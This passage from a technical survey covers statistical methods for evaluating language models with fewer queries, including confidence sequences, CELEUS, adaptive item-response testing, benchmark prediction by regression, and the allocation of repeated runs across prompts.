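The tuning in the main experiments also requires extra queries if the past results are incomplete. These queries make sense for a company that tests hundreds of variants of a model on the same questions, but less so for a single evaluation. The computation for all 2,200 test models at one budget takes under a minute on one graphics processor.

### Why the evaluator must not peek

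FAQ's interval is valid only if the evaluator fixes the number of queries in advance. Watching the interval and stopping once it gives a clear answer makes an error more likely. Suppose a company requires more than 80% accuracy, and the model's accuracy is exactly 80%. The evaluator computes an ordinary 95% interval at ten equally spaced points during testing and stops as soon as one excludes 80%. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, but the chance that at least one of the ten misses it is about 19%, and it rises with more checks.

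Stopping when the interval is narrow enough can also go wrong, because the evaluator estimates its width from the same answers. Suppose the true accuracy is 95%, and the evaluator samples uniformly and starts checking the interval after 20 questions. In 36% of evaluations, all 20 answers are right. The estimated variance is then zero, so the evaluator stops and reports an accuracy of 100% with no margin of error.

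### Confidence sequences: betting against each possible accuracy

Hsu and Shekhar replace FAQ's interval with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that have at least a 95% probability of all containing the true accuracy, so the evaluator can check it after every answer and stop for any reason.

The evaluator bets against every possible accuracy m, starting with an imaginary wealth of 1 for each m and multiplying it by some factor after every answer. The factor must never be negative, and its expected value must be at most 1 if the accuracy is m. Statisticians call such a factor an *e-value* and the running wealth an *e-process*. If m is correct, the bets are at best fair, so the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator rejects every m whose wealth has reached 20, and the remaining values form the interval.

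For example, to test m = 0.5 with uniform sampling, the evaluator can multiply the wealth by 1.5 after each right answer and by 0.5 after each wrong one. These factors average 1 if the accuracy is 0.5. Eight right answers in a row raise the wealth to 1.5⁸ ≈ 26, so the evaluator rejects 0.5.

Hsu and Shekhar compare two kinds of factor. One uses FAQ's one-round estimate φ:

1 + λ(φ − m),

where λ is the stake, chosen before the answer arrives. Since φ is unbiased, this factor has an expected value of 1 when m is correct, however poor the predictions are. But it must not become negative, so the stake on an accuracy above m can be at most

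1/(m + 1/(N q_min)),

where q_min is the smallest selection probability. For m = 0.8, the limit is 0.56 under uniform sampling but only 0.048 if some questions keep just 5% of their uniform probability. With such small stakes the wealth grows slowly, so choosing questions unequally can cost more than it gains.

The other kind of factor divides the predicted chance of the observed result by its chance under a rival set of predictions that averages m. To keep the bet fair, the rival set must be the one that is hardest to tell apart from the original predictions, which statisticians call the *reverse information projection*. Suppose the evaluator samples uniformly, predicts a 90% chance of success on every question and wants to reject m = 0.8. The rival prediction is then 80% for every question. A right answer multiplies the wealth by 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.1/0.2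 = 0.5. If the original predictions are correct, the wealth reaches 20 after about 80 queries on average.

This factor doesn't limit the stakes in the same way, but it is more sensitive to wrong predictions. If the true chance is 85% and the evaluator keeps predicting 90%, the wealth tends to shrink slowly, and the evaluator may never reject 0.8. The confidence sequence remains valid but stops narrowing.

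### Selecting questions to narrow the sequence

No selection rule makes the wealth grow fastest for every m. Hsu and Shekhar therefore focus on the two ends of the current interval and choose the probabilities that maximise expected growth in log wealth at the end where wealth is growing more slowly. They also test two mixtures of this rule with FAQ's exploration score and uniform sampling. One follows a fixed schedule, and the other samples more uniformly when the predicted chances are similar across questions.

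Hsu and Shekhar tested simulated models on 500 questions, generating most of the models from FAQ's factor model. They counted the queries needed to reduce the interval's total width to between 5 and 15 points. No rule was best for every kind of model. The simplest combination, uniform sampling with the φ-based factor, was competitive throughout. Sfyraki and Wang had found much the same for questions arriving in a stream. The φ-based factor did much worse with Hsu and Shekhar's growth rule than with uniform sampling, even when they gave the method the true chance of success on every question, as the limit on stakes would suggest.

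These results are preliminary. Each average in the comparison of the four rules comes from only 16 runs, so a single miss changes the measured coverage by about 6 percentage points. The program also tests only a few hundred values of m, a shortcut that Hsu and Shekhar say is not valid in general.

A confidence sequence allows stopping at any time, but it is wider than an ordinary confidence interval. For normally distributed scores, the difference from a 95% interval is about 55%, even at the sample size where a standard sequence has been tuned to be narrowest. Matching the ordinary interval's width takes about 2.4 times as many queries, which would cancel much of FAQ's reduction in queries.

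### CELEUS: stopping at a target width

*CELEUS* also uses e-processes, but draws inputs without replacement and saves labels rather than queries . Before the evaluation, each input gets a predicted loss L̃. After each new label, the evaluator computes

S = (observed losses so far + predicted losses of all other inputs)/N + (L − L̃)/(N q),

where L and L̃ are the new input's actual and predicted losses, q is its selection probability among the remaining inputs, and the "observed losses so far" leave out the new one. This resembles the terms in LURE, with predictions filling in for the labels not yet collected. Given the past, the expected value of S is the pool's true average loss, so the evaluator can use it to bet against every candidate value. Half the starting wealth goes on the true loss being higher than the candidate, and half on its being lower.

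The ideal selection probabilities are proportional to the size of the prediction errors, |L − L̃|, apart from a minimum probability for every input. Since the actual loss L is unknown, the main experiments replace it with 1 if the target and a smaller surrogate model disagree and 0 if they agree. The predicted loss L̃ is one minus the sum of the target's squared label probabilities. If the target gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, for example, the predicted loss is 0.18. The input's score, which estimates the size of the error, is then 0.18 if the surrogate agrees and 0.82 if it disagrees. The evaluator draws in proportion to these scores 60% of the time and uniformly the other 40%. The large uniform share keeps the weights small, which matters for the stakes.

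The tests measured error rates for four large language models, with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models as surrogates. The table gives the median number of labels, over six pairs of surrogate and target, needed for a 95% interval with a total width of 5 percentage points.

| Dataset | Pool | Uniform sampling, standard e-process | Uniform sampling, formula for S with L̃ = 0 | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
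| SST-2 (film reviews) | 68,221 | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU | 115,700 | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (news topics) | 127,600 | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The full method used 54% to 62% fewer labels than the standard e-process. Much of this reduction comes from the formula alone, without predictions or active choice. Adding both reduced the number of labels by a further 18% on SST-2, 37% on MMLU and 30% on AG News. Active choice lowered the variance of S by 27%, 20% and 5% on these datasets, respectively, compared with uniform sampling.

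These label counts are still high. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, a uniform sample of

ln(40)/(2 × 0.025²) ≈ 2,950

labels always gives a 95% interval 5 points wide, whatever the accuracy. The evaluator can calculate this number in advance, so there is no need to peek, and no surrogate is involved. CELEUS needed more labels than this on all three datasets. On MMLU, where separate averages for each pair are available, it needed fewer for three of the six, with a low of about 1,480 labels. The approximate interval that FAQ uses would need at most about 1,540 uniformly sampled labels.

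Part of the gap arises because the reported interval covers accuracy on future inputs as well as on the pool, which the method treats as a random sample of those inputs. The method adds a separate allowance for this, which accounts for 0.8 to 1.1 of the 5 points. A uniform sample from such a pool is also a random sample of future inputs, so Hoeffding's interval covers both accuracies without an allowance.

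A confidence sequence is more useful when the evaluator doesn't know in advance how precise the answer must be. For example, an evaluator deciding whether a model is more than 80% accurate can stop early if the accuracy is 95% and continue if it is 82%.

Without such a guarantee, adapting to the labels can make intervals miss the true value too often. *CELEUS* compares its method with Cer-Eval, an earlier one that repeatedly redivides the pool using the labels collected so far. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, Cer-Eval's 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time when the evaluation stopped, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS.

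### Outcomes that change from run to run

FAQ and CELEUS treat the model's outcome on each question, right or wrong, as fixed. Hsu and Shekhar allow for chance in their analysis, but their experiments measure coverage against one recorded set of outcomes. If the evaluator ran the whole pool again, some outcomes would change, and so would the accuracy. An interval for the recorded outcomes does not account for that variation.

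The difference is small for large pools. If the model has a 50% chance of success on every question, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points across complete runs. On GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, the standard deviation is 3.6 points, so even querying every question once gives only a rough estimate of the average pass rate, and a better estimate requires repeated runs.

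## Predicting a full benchmark score from a subset, and whether selection beats random choice

Wu and colleagues draw questions with known probabilities, so Factorized Active Querying stays unbiased even when its predictions are wrong. Other methods also learn from earlier models' results but lack this protection. They test a new model on a small set of questions and report a predicted score for the whole pool, an approach researchers call *benchmark prediction*. The predicted score can be biased, which an evaluator may accept if the random error falls enough. At 80% accuracy, the average score on 50 random questions has a standard error of 5.7 points, while a method with a bias of 2 points and a random error of 3 would typically be off by 3.6. But asking more questions may not remove the bias, and the new model's answers may not reveal it.

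### Adaptive tests

Some school exams choose each question according to how the pupil has done so far. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, do the same for language models. They use *item response theory*, which gives a model with ability θ the following chance of answering question j correctly:

pⱼ = σ(aⱼ(θ − bⱼ)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in Wu and colleagues' factor model. The difficulty bⱼ is the ability at which the chance is 50%, and the discrimination aⱼ measures how sharply the chance rises with ability. The evaluator fits both to earlier models' results and then keeps them fixed.

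The next question is the one with the highest *Fisher information*, aⱼ²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which measures how much an answer helps to estimate the ability θ. Suppose the pool has four questions and the evaluator starts with a standard normal distribution for θ, so the first estimate is 0.

| Question | Discrimination | Difficulty | Chance of success | Information at the start | Information if C is right | Information if C is wrong |
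|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| B | 1.5 | −2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.49 | | |
| D | 2 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The evaluator asks question C first. If the answer is right, the ability estimate rises to 0.66 and the hard question D comes next; if it is wrong, the estimate falls to −0.33 and the easy question B comes next. Question A has even odds of a right answer at the start, but the evaluator would never learn much from it because ability hardly affects those odds. In real benchmarks, many questions like this have the wrong reference answer. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 known mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in Hofmann and colleagues' adaptive sets.

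*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method, ATLAS, which adds a third number per question for the chance of guessing right. ATLAS picks each question at random from the five most informative ones and stops when the standard error of the ability estimate, which is one over the square root of the total information, falls below a chosen threshold. Each test has between 30 and 500 questions.

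### Why ability is not accuracy

An adaptive test gives strong models hard questions and weak models easy ones, so both may answer about half correctly. The share of correct answers is therefore not an estimate of accuracy on the pool. The ability estimate corrects for the difference in difficulty, but it doesn't measure accuracy on the pool either.

Accuracy counts every question equally. In Hofmann and colleagues' statistical model, the ability estimate for a given set of questions depends on the answers only through the sum of the discriminations of the questions answered correctly. Two models with the same number of right answers can therefore have different abilities. Li, Tang and colleagues report two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but had abilities of 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher ability did better on the harder questions, which also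 had higher discriminations.

To estimate accuracy, an evaluator has to convert the ability estimate back by averaging the predicted chances of success over the pool, using real results where they are known. Any misfit in the response model then adds error to the accuracy estimate. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, 48 adaptive questions gave an average ability error of 0.064, against 0.103 for 100 random questions. After conversion to accuracy, the adaptive test was off by 2.3 points and the random one by 2.1, so the adaptive test still needed only about half as many questions for a similar error. On WinoGrande, the error was 4.8 points with 70 adaptive questions and 4.9 with 100 random ones. Simply taking the share of correct answers on 100 random questions gives an average error of at most 4.0 points, whatever the model's accuracy, so the conversion probably added a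 systematic error on WinoGrande.

Hofmann and colleagues wanted to follow models during training, and did not measure errors in accuracy. They tested 61 to 94 saved versions of each of six models on six benchmarks. They measured how well a score on one benchmark predicted a model's rank on a related one, and how much the score jumped between successive versions. The table shows their results with 50 questions per benchmark, where lower is better.

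| Method | Error in predicted rank | Variation between versions |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, accuracy | 15.2 | 19.1 |
| Random questions, ability | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| Adaptive questions, ability | 8.8 | 6.5 |

Scoring by ability accounts for most of the improvement in predicted rank, and choosing questions adaptively for most of the reduction in noise.

Both methods depend on which models' results were used to estimate the difficulties. Questions that none of Hofmann and colleagues' 102 earlier models solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the test cannot tell them apart when it is used on a stronger model. Li, Tang and colleagues fitted ATLAS to models released before May 2024 and tested it on later ones, using the science questions in ARC. At the strictest stopping threshold, its accuracy estimates were off by 4.4 points on average, compared with 3.2 when the models were split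 at random.

### Learning which question to ask

A single ability number cannot represent a model that is good at arithmetic but poor at common sense. *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) replaces that number with a neural network called a *neural process*. The network takes the text of the prompts tested so far and the model's scores on them, summarises the model as a list of numbers, and predicts its scores on the remaining prompts. It can handle graded scores as well as right and wrong answers.

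They choose the prompts by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work. Training uses earlier models whose results are all on record:

1. Hide one earlier model's scores.
2. Let the selection policy pick a prompt, given the scores revealed so far and the network's predictions and uncertainty for the others.
3. Reveal the score and update the predictions.
4. Reward the policy by the fall in the average squared prediction error on the hidden prompts. If the error falls from 0.20 to 0.18 per prompt, the reward is 0.02.
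5. Repeat until the budget runs out, then give a final reward for the accuracy of the remaining predictions.

The intermediate rewards show which choices helped, which would be hard to determine from the final reward alone. When testing a new model, the evaluator uses the trained policy and needs no rewards.

As with Active Surrogate Estimators, choosing the prompt with the most uncertain score may not help much, because an inherently unpredictable result reveals little about the other prompts. Li, Ma and colleagues compared their learned policy with this method, random choice, fixed sets found by clustering or search, and a rule that picks the prompt expected to reveal most about the model. They report that the learned policy performed best and needed the fewest prompts.

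However, the reward does not quite match the goal of estimating an average score. If every hidden score is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the network predicts 0.5 for each, the squared error is 0.25 per prompt, but the predicted average is nearly right. If every prediction is exactly 0.1 too high, the squared error is 0.01 per prompt, but the predicted average is 10 percentage points too high.

### A random sample and a regression

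*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) questions whether careful selection matters. It compares 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results from at least 84 models. Each method could test a new model on 50 questions.

One of their simplest methods picks the 50 questions at random and fits a *ridge regression*, a linear regression that keeps its weights small. Each earlier model is one training example, with its 50 results as inputs and its full score as the output. The evaluator then feeds in the new model's 50 results to predict its full score.

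They also adapted augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW). It fits a separate regression for the new model to predict its result on a question from the earlier models' results on that question. It then puts these predictions into the difference estimator described in the first section. The estimate has a small bias here because the regression is fitted to the same 50 results, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

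Zhang and colleagues ran two kinds of test. In one, they split the models at random, so the new models resembled the earlier ones. In the other, the earlier models were the weakest half and the new ones were the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points across the 19 benchmarks.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
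|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions, plain average | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random questions, regression | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random sets, regression | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Clustered questions, weighted average | 4.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Clustering and item response theory | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random questions, AIPW | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, the regression reduced the error by 37%, and choosing the best of 10,000 random sets reduced it only slightly more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from learning to predict the score, and that the choice of questions matters little.

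For stronger models, the regression's error was about three times that of the plain average. Asking 200 questions hardly reduced it, which shows that most of the error is bias. A regression fitted only to weak models tends to pull its predictions towards their scores. Suppose the earlier models average 50%, and the regression predicts only 60% of a new model's lead over them. A model with 90% accuracy then gets a prediction of 74%, however many questions it answers.

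AIPW was the only method that beat the plain average for stronger models, and it did so on 18 of 19 benchmarks. But with 50 questions, its error was only 12.6% lower, equivalent to using about 30% more random questions. With 200 questions, its error was only 2.3% lower.

Zhang and colleagues also say that a random sample of twice the size beats every method, even for similar models, but their averages do not support this at the smallest budget of 50 questions. The regression with 50 questions was off by 2.9 points, while a plain average of 100 random questions was off by 3.3. A plain average of 200 random questions was about as accurate as the best methods with 100.

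### One well-chosen set for all models

In *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) accept that regression is the right tool but argue that it works better with well-chosen questions. They choose one set of questions and use it for every new model, so the method is not adaptive.

The method selects questions whose results reveal a lot about a model's full score and little about each other. It measures both with *mutual information*, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The evaluator starts with the question that reveals most about the full score, then repeatedly adds the question with the highest ratio of information about the full score to average information about the questions already chosen. If two algebra questions separate strong from weak models equally well but nearly every model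 gets both right or both wrong, choosing one makes the other a much weaker candidate.

The prediction uses a version of ridge regression that also includes pairs of answers, so solving two particular questions together may raise the predicted score by more than the sum of what each adds alone.

They tested this on 13 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, using sets of 5% to 15% of the questions. With 30 or 50 earlier models, the method had the lowest errors and ranked new models most accurately. With only 15 earlier models, it could not reliably identify informative questions, and an item-response method that picks a representative set had lower errors. The advantage also shrank on tasks with graded scores, where their selection was not consistently better than searching through 10,000 random sets. The improved regression helped older selection methods too, so part of the gain comes from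 the regression rather than the choice of questions.

Bowyer and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that a corrected estimate like AIPW works best for models outside the range of the earlier models. The selection method from Bowyer's group favours questions of medium difficulty, and a much stronger model may get all of these right. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the method for models far better or worse than the earlier ones, and recommend it for tasks such as tracking a model through training.

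### BayesAME: selecting only when past results tell questions apart

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, claims to refute the case for random selection. Its method puts two questions in the same bucket if every earlier model got the same result on both. Before testing, it predicts that the new model's score in each bucket will equal the earlier models' average there. It also assumes that if the earlier models behaved similarly on two buckets, the new model will too, so a surprising success in one bucket raises the predictions for similar ones. The evaluator next asks the question that should most reduce uncertainty about the overall score.

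If many questions share a bucket, past results don't distinguish them, although some may be much harder than others for the new model. BayesAME then chooses questions at random and corrects its predictions in much the same way as AIPW. Questions often share a bucket when scores are only right or wrong. Ten earlier models can produce at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of results, so most of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions would have to share a pattern with another question. Where models output probabilities, Cordero Encinar and colleagues therefore also use the probability of the correct answer, which is rarely exactly the same for two questions.

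The next table compares active and random selection within BayesAME. In the tests on stronger models, the ten best models were treated as new, and the evaluator had no results from the next-best 20%. Each figure summarises the error over all budgets up to the full pool, so lower is better.

| Benchmark and type of score | New models | Plain average | AIPW | BayesAME, random | BayesAME, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
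| GPQA, right or wrong | similar | 76.5 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 61.5 |
| GPQA, right or wrong | stronger | 81.7 | 73.4 | 72.7 | 68.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, right or wrong | similar | 40.2 | 30.7 | 30.2 | not used |
| MMLU-Pro, probability | similar | 27.8 | 17.2 | 17.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, probability | stronger | 40.8 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 26.8 |

The AIPW column shows results for a Bayesian version of the method. With random questions, BayesAME did about as well as this version, so in both papers an evaluator can beat the plain average without choosing questions. The papers differ on how much active selection adds. Active selection lowered the summary error by a further 7% on GPQA and 23% on MMLU-Pro with probabilities, for similar models. Across all benchmarks with right-or-wrong scores, BayesAME fell back on random choice in 7 of 12 settings and improved on it by 5% to 13% in the other five.

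These results are hard to compare with Zhang and colleagues' because the summary error gives more weight to large budgets. An error after testing half the pool counts ten times as much as the same error after testing a twentieth. Zhang and colleagues tested 50 to 200 questions, the range where an evaluator has the most to save. The weighting also explains why a version of their regression, which did well for similar models, looks worse than the plain average on GPQA here (99.1 against 76.5), since the regression does not converge to the true score as the budget grows.

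When the method uses probabilities, it estimates the average probability of the correct answer instead of the accuracy that most benchmarks report. This probability varies less between questions than right-or-wrong results do, so the lower errors are also not directly comparable. Even the plain average's error fell, from 40.2 to 27.8 on MMLU-Pro.

BayesAME needs every earlier model's result on every question. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) avoids this requirement by comparing models through their saved answers, even when the models answered different questions.

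### When no selection rule can beat uniform sampling

All of these methods use past results or the text of the questions to tell one question from another. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, prove a limit on what adaptive choice can do without such information. In the simplest case, each query shows whether the system gets one question right, and the evaluator can afford m of the N questions. For any selection rule and any estimator, there is some pool on which the mean squared error is at least

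(N − m)(N + 2) / (6N²(m + 2)).

The proof relies on symmetry:

1. Imagine that the number of right answers in the pool is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N, and that chance alone decides which questions they belong to.
2. At the start, every question has the same chance of a right answer, so it makes no difference which one the evaluator asks.
3. Each result changes the evaluator's view of the overall accuracy, but it changes the chance for every unasked question by the same amount. After three right answers out of four, the chance is 4/6 for each of them.
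4. The next choice therefore makes no difference either. Whatever the rule, the evaluator sees right and wrong answers with the same probabilities as under uniform sampling without replacement.
5. Averaged over these imagined pools, no adaptive method can have a lower error than the best estimator based on uniform sampling. The error on the worst pool is at least as large as this average, which gives the bound.

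For a pool of 10,000 questions and 100 queries, the bound corresponds to a typical error of 4.0 points. The plain average of a uniform sample has a typical error of 5.0 points in the worst case, which is when accuracy is 50%. To guarantee a typical error of 1 point on every possible pool, any method needs at least about 1,430 queries, and uniform sampling with a plain average needs 2,000. Clever selection cannot narrow this gap, because the argument in steps 2 to 4 also holds when the number of right answers is fixed. Adaptive choice therefore gains nothing at any particular accuracy when chance decides which questions the system gets right.

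The limit does not apply to an evaluator in the 80/20 example who knows which inputs are hard, because the inputs are then no longer interchangeable. Past results can also show which inputs are hard, but the worst-case bound remains because a new model's successes may be unrelated to those of earlier models. How much selection saves therefore depends on how closely the new model resembles the old ones, which the evaluator cannot be sure of before testing it.

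## Dividing repeated runs among prompts to estimate an average score

Most of the methods described so far choose which prompts to run and treat each result as fixed, although a language model's results vary from run to run. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) evaluates models on AIME, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Even with 16 runs per problem, a model's average score varied by several percentage points between evaluations, so the paper reports averages over 128 runs. An evaluator therefore has to decide how many runs to make and how to divide them among the prompts.

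### Variance between prompts and between runs

Suppose an evaluator draws N prompts at random and runs each one R times. The average score varies because some prompts are harder than others, and because runs on the same prompt differ. Let B be the variance of the pass rates between prompts. The variance between runs on a prompt with pass rate p is p(1 − p), and W is the average of this over all prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied this standard decomposition to language models. The variance of the average score is

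(B + W/R)/N.

More prompts reduce both parts, but more runs per prompt reduce only the second. With one run per prompt, B + W equals the usual θ(1 − θ), where θ is the average pass rate, so we cannot estimate B and W separately from those runs alone.

In the 80/20 example, the system gets hard inputs right half the time. If it either always passes or always fails each prompt, hard or easy, W is zero and repeated runs add no information. If instead every hard prompt has a pass rate of 0.5 and every easy one 0.99, B is 0.038 and W is 0.058. With 100 prompts, going from one run per prompt to unlimited runs would then lower the standard error from 3.1 to 2.0 points.

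Using the same runs on new prompts would reduce the standard error more. With 400 runs, the standard error is 1.6 points for 400 prompts run once and 2.3 points for 100 prompts run four times. With M runs in total and R runs per prompt, the variance is (RB + W)/M, which grows with R. If new prompts take no extra money or effort to obtain, it is best to run each prompt once.

### When repeated runs pay

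New prompts usually cost something, because someone has to write and check them. If a new prompt costs as much as c runs, the best number of runs per prompt is

R* = √(cW/B).

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*) estimated B and W for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They ran each model five times on each problem under each of two sets of instructions, and scored the resulting 15,840 programs with LeetCode's own tests. W was about 0.28 times B, so R* exceeds 1 when a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs. But the number of runs must be whole, so two runs per problem beat one only when a problem costs more than about seven runs, which would be $70 for an agent that costs $10 per run. Five runs per problem would be ideal if a problem cost as much as 88 runs.

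Repetition could not have helped much on this benchmark. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so most problems had little run-to-run variation to average out.

These figures are for a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word, and many evaluations use values from 0.6 to 1.0. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared two temperatures on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. At 0.8, the variance between runs was larger than at 0.2 and the variance between questions was smaller, but the total variance was similar.

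Lowering the temperature to remove the variation between runs can therefore backfire. In an example by Miller, the pass rates on a true/false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two runs per question cut the variance by a third, and unlimited runs cut it by two thirds. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every pass rate becomes 0 or 1. W falls to 0 but B triples to 1/4, so the total variance is the same as for a single run before, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it. Temperature zero can also change the average score, which rises from 67% to 75% if the pass rates are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1.

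Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variance between questions cancels in the difference between two models' scores, while the variance between runs remains for both models. Wang measured both sources of variance for more than 100,000 pairs of models, and the variance between runs was usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an evaluator who ignores the pairing can typically detect only differences of 11 points or more. Comparing the models question by question lowers this minimum to 8 points, and also averaging many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

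Scores also vary with the wording of the prompt. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that averaging over several wordings reduces this variation, but no number of runs removes the effect of a fixed choice such as the temperature or the scoring method. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, tested seven small open models on 20 rewordings of each question and found that accuracy with the original wording differed from the average over rewordings by up to 15 points. They suggest running each of several wordings once instead of repeating one wording.

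### A fixed set of prompts

So far the prompts have been a random sample from a larger population. If the evaluator only wants the average pass rate on these N prompts, the variance no longer includes B. It is W/(NR), so only more runs can reduce the error.

Confusing the average score on the tested problems with the average on new problems gives the wrong interval. In Zhou and colleagues' study, each model ran five times on each of 99 problems under one set of instructions, for a total of 495 runs. Treating these as 495 independent results gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, because five runs on one problem provide little more information about other problems than one run does. For the 99 tested problems, the same interval is about twice as wide as necessary, because it counts differences in difficulty as random error. With correct intervals for new problems,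 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

Even on a fixed benchmark, running every prompt the same number of times reduces the error in the average score slowly. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 32 runs on each of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, one model's score was still uncertain by 1.85 points either way. Halving that uncertainty would take 128 runs per problem. The paper's method therefore keeps every prompt but divides the runs unequally among them.

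If prompt i gets nᵢ runs, the variance of the average is the sum over prompts of

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(N² nᵢ).

This is stratified sampling with every prompt as its own group, so Neyman allocation makes nᵢ, the number of runs for prompt i, proportional to √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the prompt's pass rate. Suppose 50 of 100 prompts have a pass rate of 0.5, and the model always passes or always fails each of the others. With eight runs per prompt, the standard error of the average score is 1.25 points. The predictable prompts add nothing to this error, so their runs can go to the other 50 prompts, which then get 16 each. This halves the variance and lowers the standard error to 0.88 points. In practice, every prompt needs at least one run, which leaves 15 for each unpredictable prompt and reduces the variance to 53% of the original.

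### What goes wrong with a small pilot

The evaluator does not know the pass rates in advance, but can run every prompt a few times as a *pilot* to estimate the standard deviations, then divide the remaining runs accordingly. Jo and Wilson describe this procedure. Its weakness, already seen with groups of inputs, is that a prompt whose pilot runs all agree gets no further runs.

A prompt with a pass rate of 90% passes all four pilot runs 66% of the time, and the naive rule then stops and records a pass rate of 100%. If the pilot results are mixed, further runs pull the estimate back towards 90%. Even with unlimited further runs in those cases, the average estimate would be 96.6%. Prompts with a pass rate of 10% have the opposite bias, but the biases cancel only if the benchmark has as many hard prompts as easy ones.

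The loss of precision can also be severe. Morikawa and colleagues simulated a pool of five groups with error rates from 2% to 35%, in which the largest group had the fewest errors. Neyman allocation based on a small pilot gave 3.8 to 37.9 times the mean squared error of the ideal allocation. A version that updated its estimates after every label gave 4.7 to 78.8 times the ideal, while an equal split gave at most 1.49 times. A larger budget widens the gap from the ideal, because a neglected group's contribution to the error never shrinks. On CivilComments, the pilot-based rule went from 1.3 times the ideal error with 100 labels to 15.7 times with 2,000.

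The naive rule can be less precise than an equal split even when no estimate is zero. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied experiments that compare a treated group with an untreated one. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20 people, Neyman allocation is less precise than an equal split if the ratio of the two standard deviations is between 0.70 and 1.43. With 50 people, the range is 0.81 to 1.23. When the standard deviations are similar, an unequal split can improve precision only slightly, and errors in the estimates easily outweigh that gain. For comparison, prompts with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.2 have a ratio of 1.25.

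Cai and Rafi also show that, with two groups, Neyman allocation can at best halve the variance of an equal split but can increase it without limit. With many prompts the ideal gain can be larger, but a pilot with a few runs per prompt gives much poorer estimates than a pilot with ten people per group.

### Speculative Evaluation

Shen and colleagues also use a pilot, but they let the results on all the prompts inform the estimate for each one. Their method, Speculative Evaluation, has five steps:

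1. Before testing, choose the number of pilot runs per prompt and the weight w that the pilot will have in the final estimate. The choice depends only on the number of prompts and the budget.
2. Run every prompt the chosen number of times and count the passes.
3. Estimate each prompt's variance from its own count and a model fitted to all the counts.
4. Give every prompt one new run, then give each further run to the prompt where it most reduces the expected variance of the average.
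5. Report w × (pilot average) + (1 − w) × (average of the pass rates in the new runs).

The model in step 3 is *hierarchical*, meaning that it describes the benchmark as a whole as well as each prompt. It assumes that the prompts' pass rates come from a Beta distribution with unknown mean ξ and spread δ, where δ is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, B/(B + W). δ ranges from 0 to 1. All the prompts have similar pass rates if δ is near 0, and almost every pass rate is close to 0 or 1 if δ is near 1. The model starts by treating every value of ξ and δ as equally likely, and the pilot results show which values fit.

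For given values of ξ and δ, let κ = (1 − δ)/δ. A prompt that passed S of m pilot runs then has an expected variance of

(ξκ + S)((1 − ξ)κ + m − S) / ((κ + m)(κ + m + 1)).

The method averages this over the plausible values of ξ and δ. The result is never zero, so a prompt that passed every pilot run still counts as somewhat uncertain, to a degree that depends on the other prompts. The table shows roughly how many new runs a prompt gets after four pilot runs, relative to a prompt that passed two of the four, when the mean pass rate is 0.5.

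| Passes in four pilot runs | Naive rule | Hierarchical, δ = 0.5 | Hierarchical, δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
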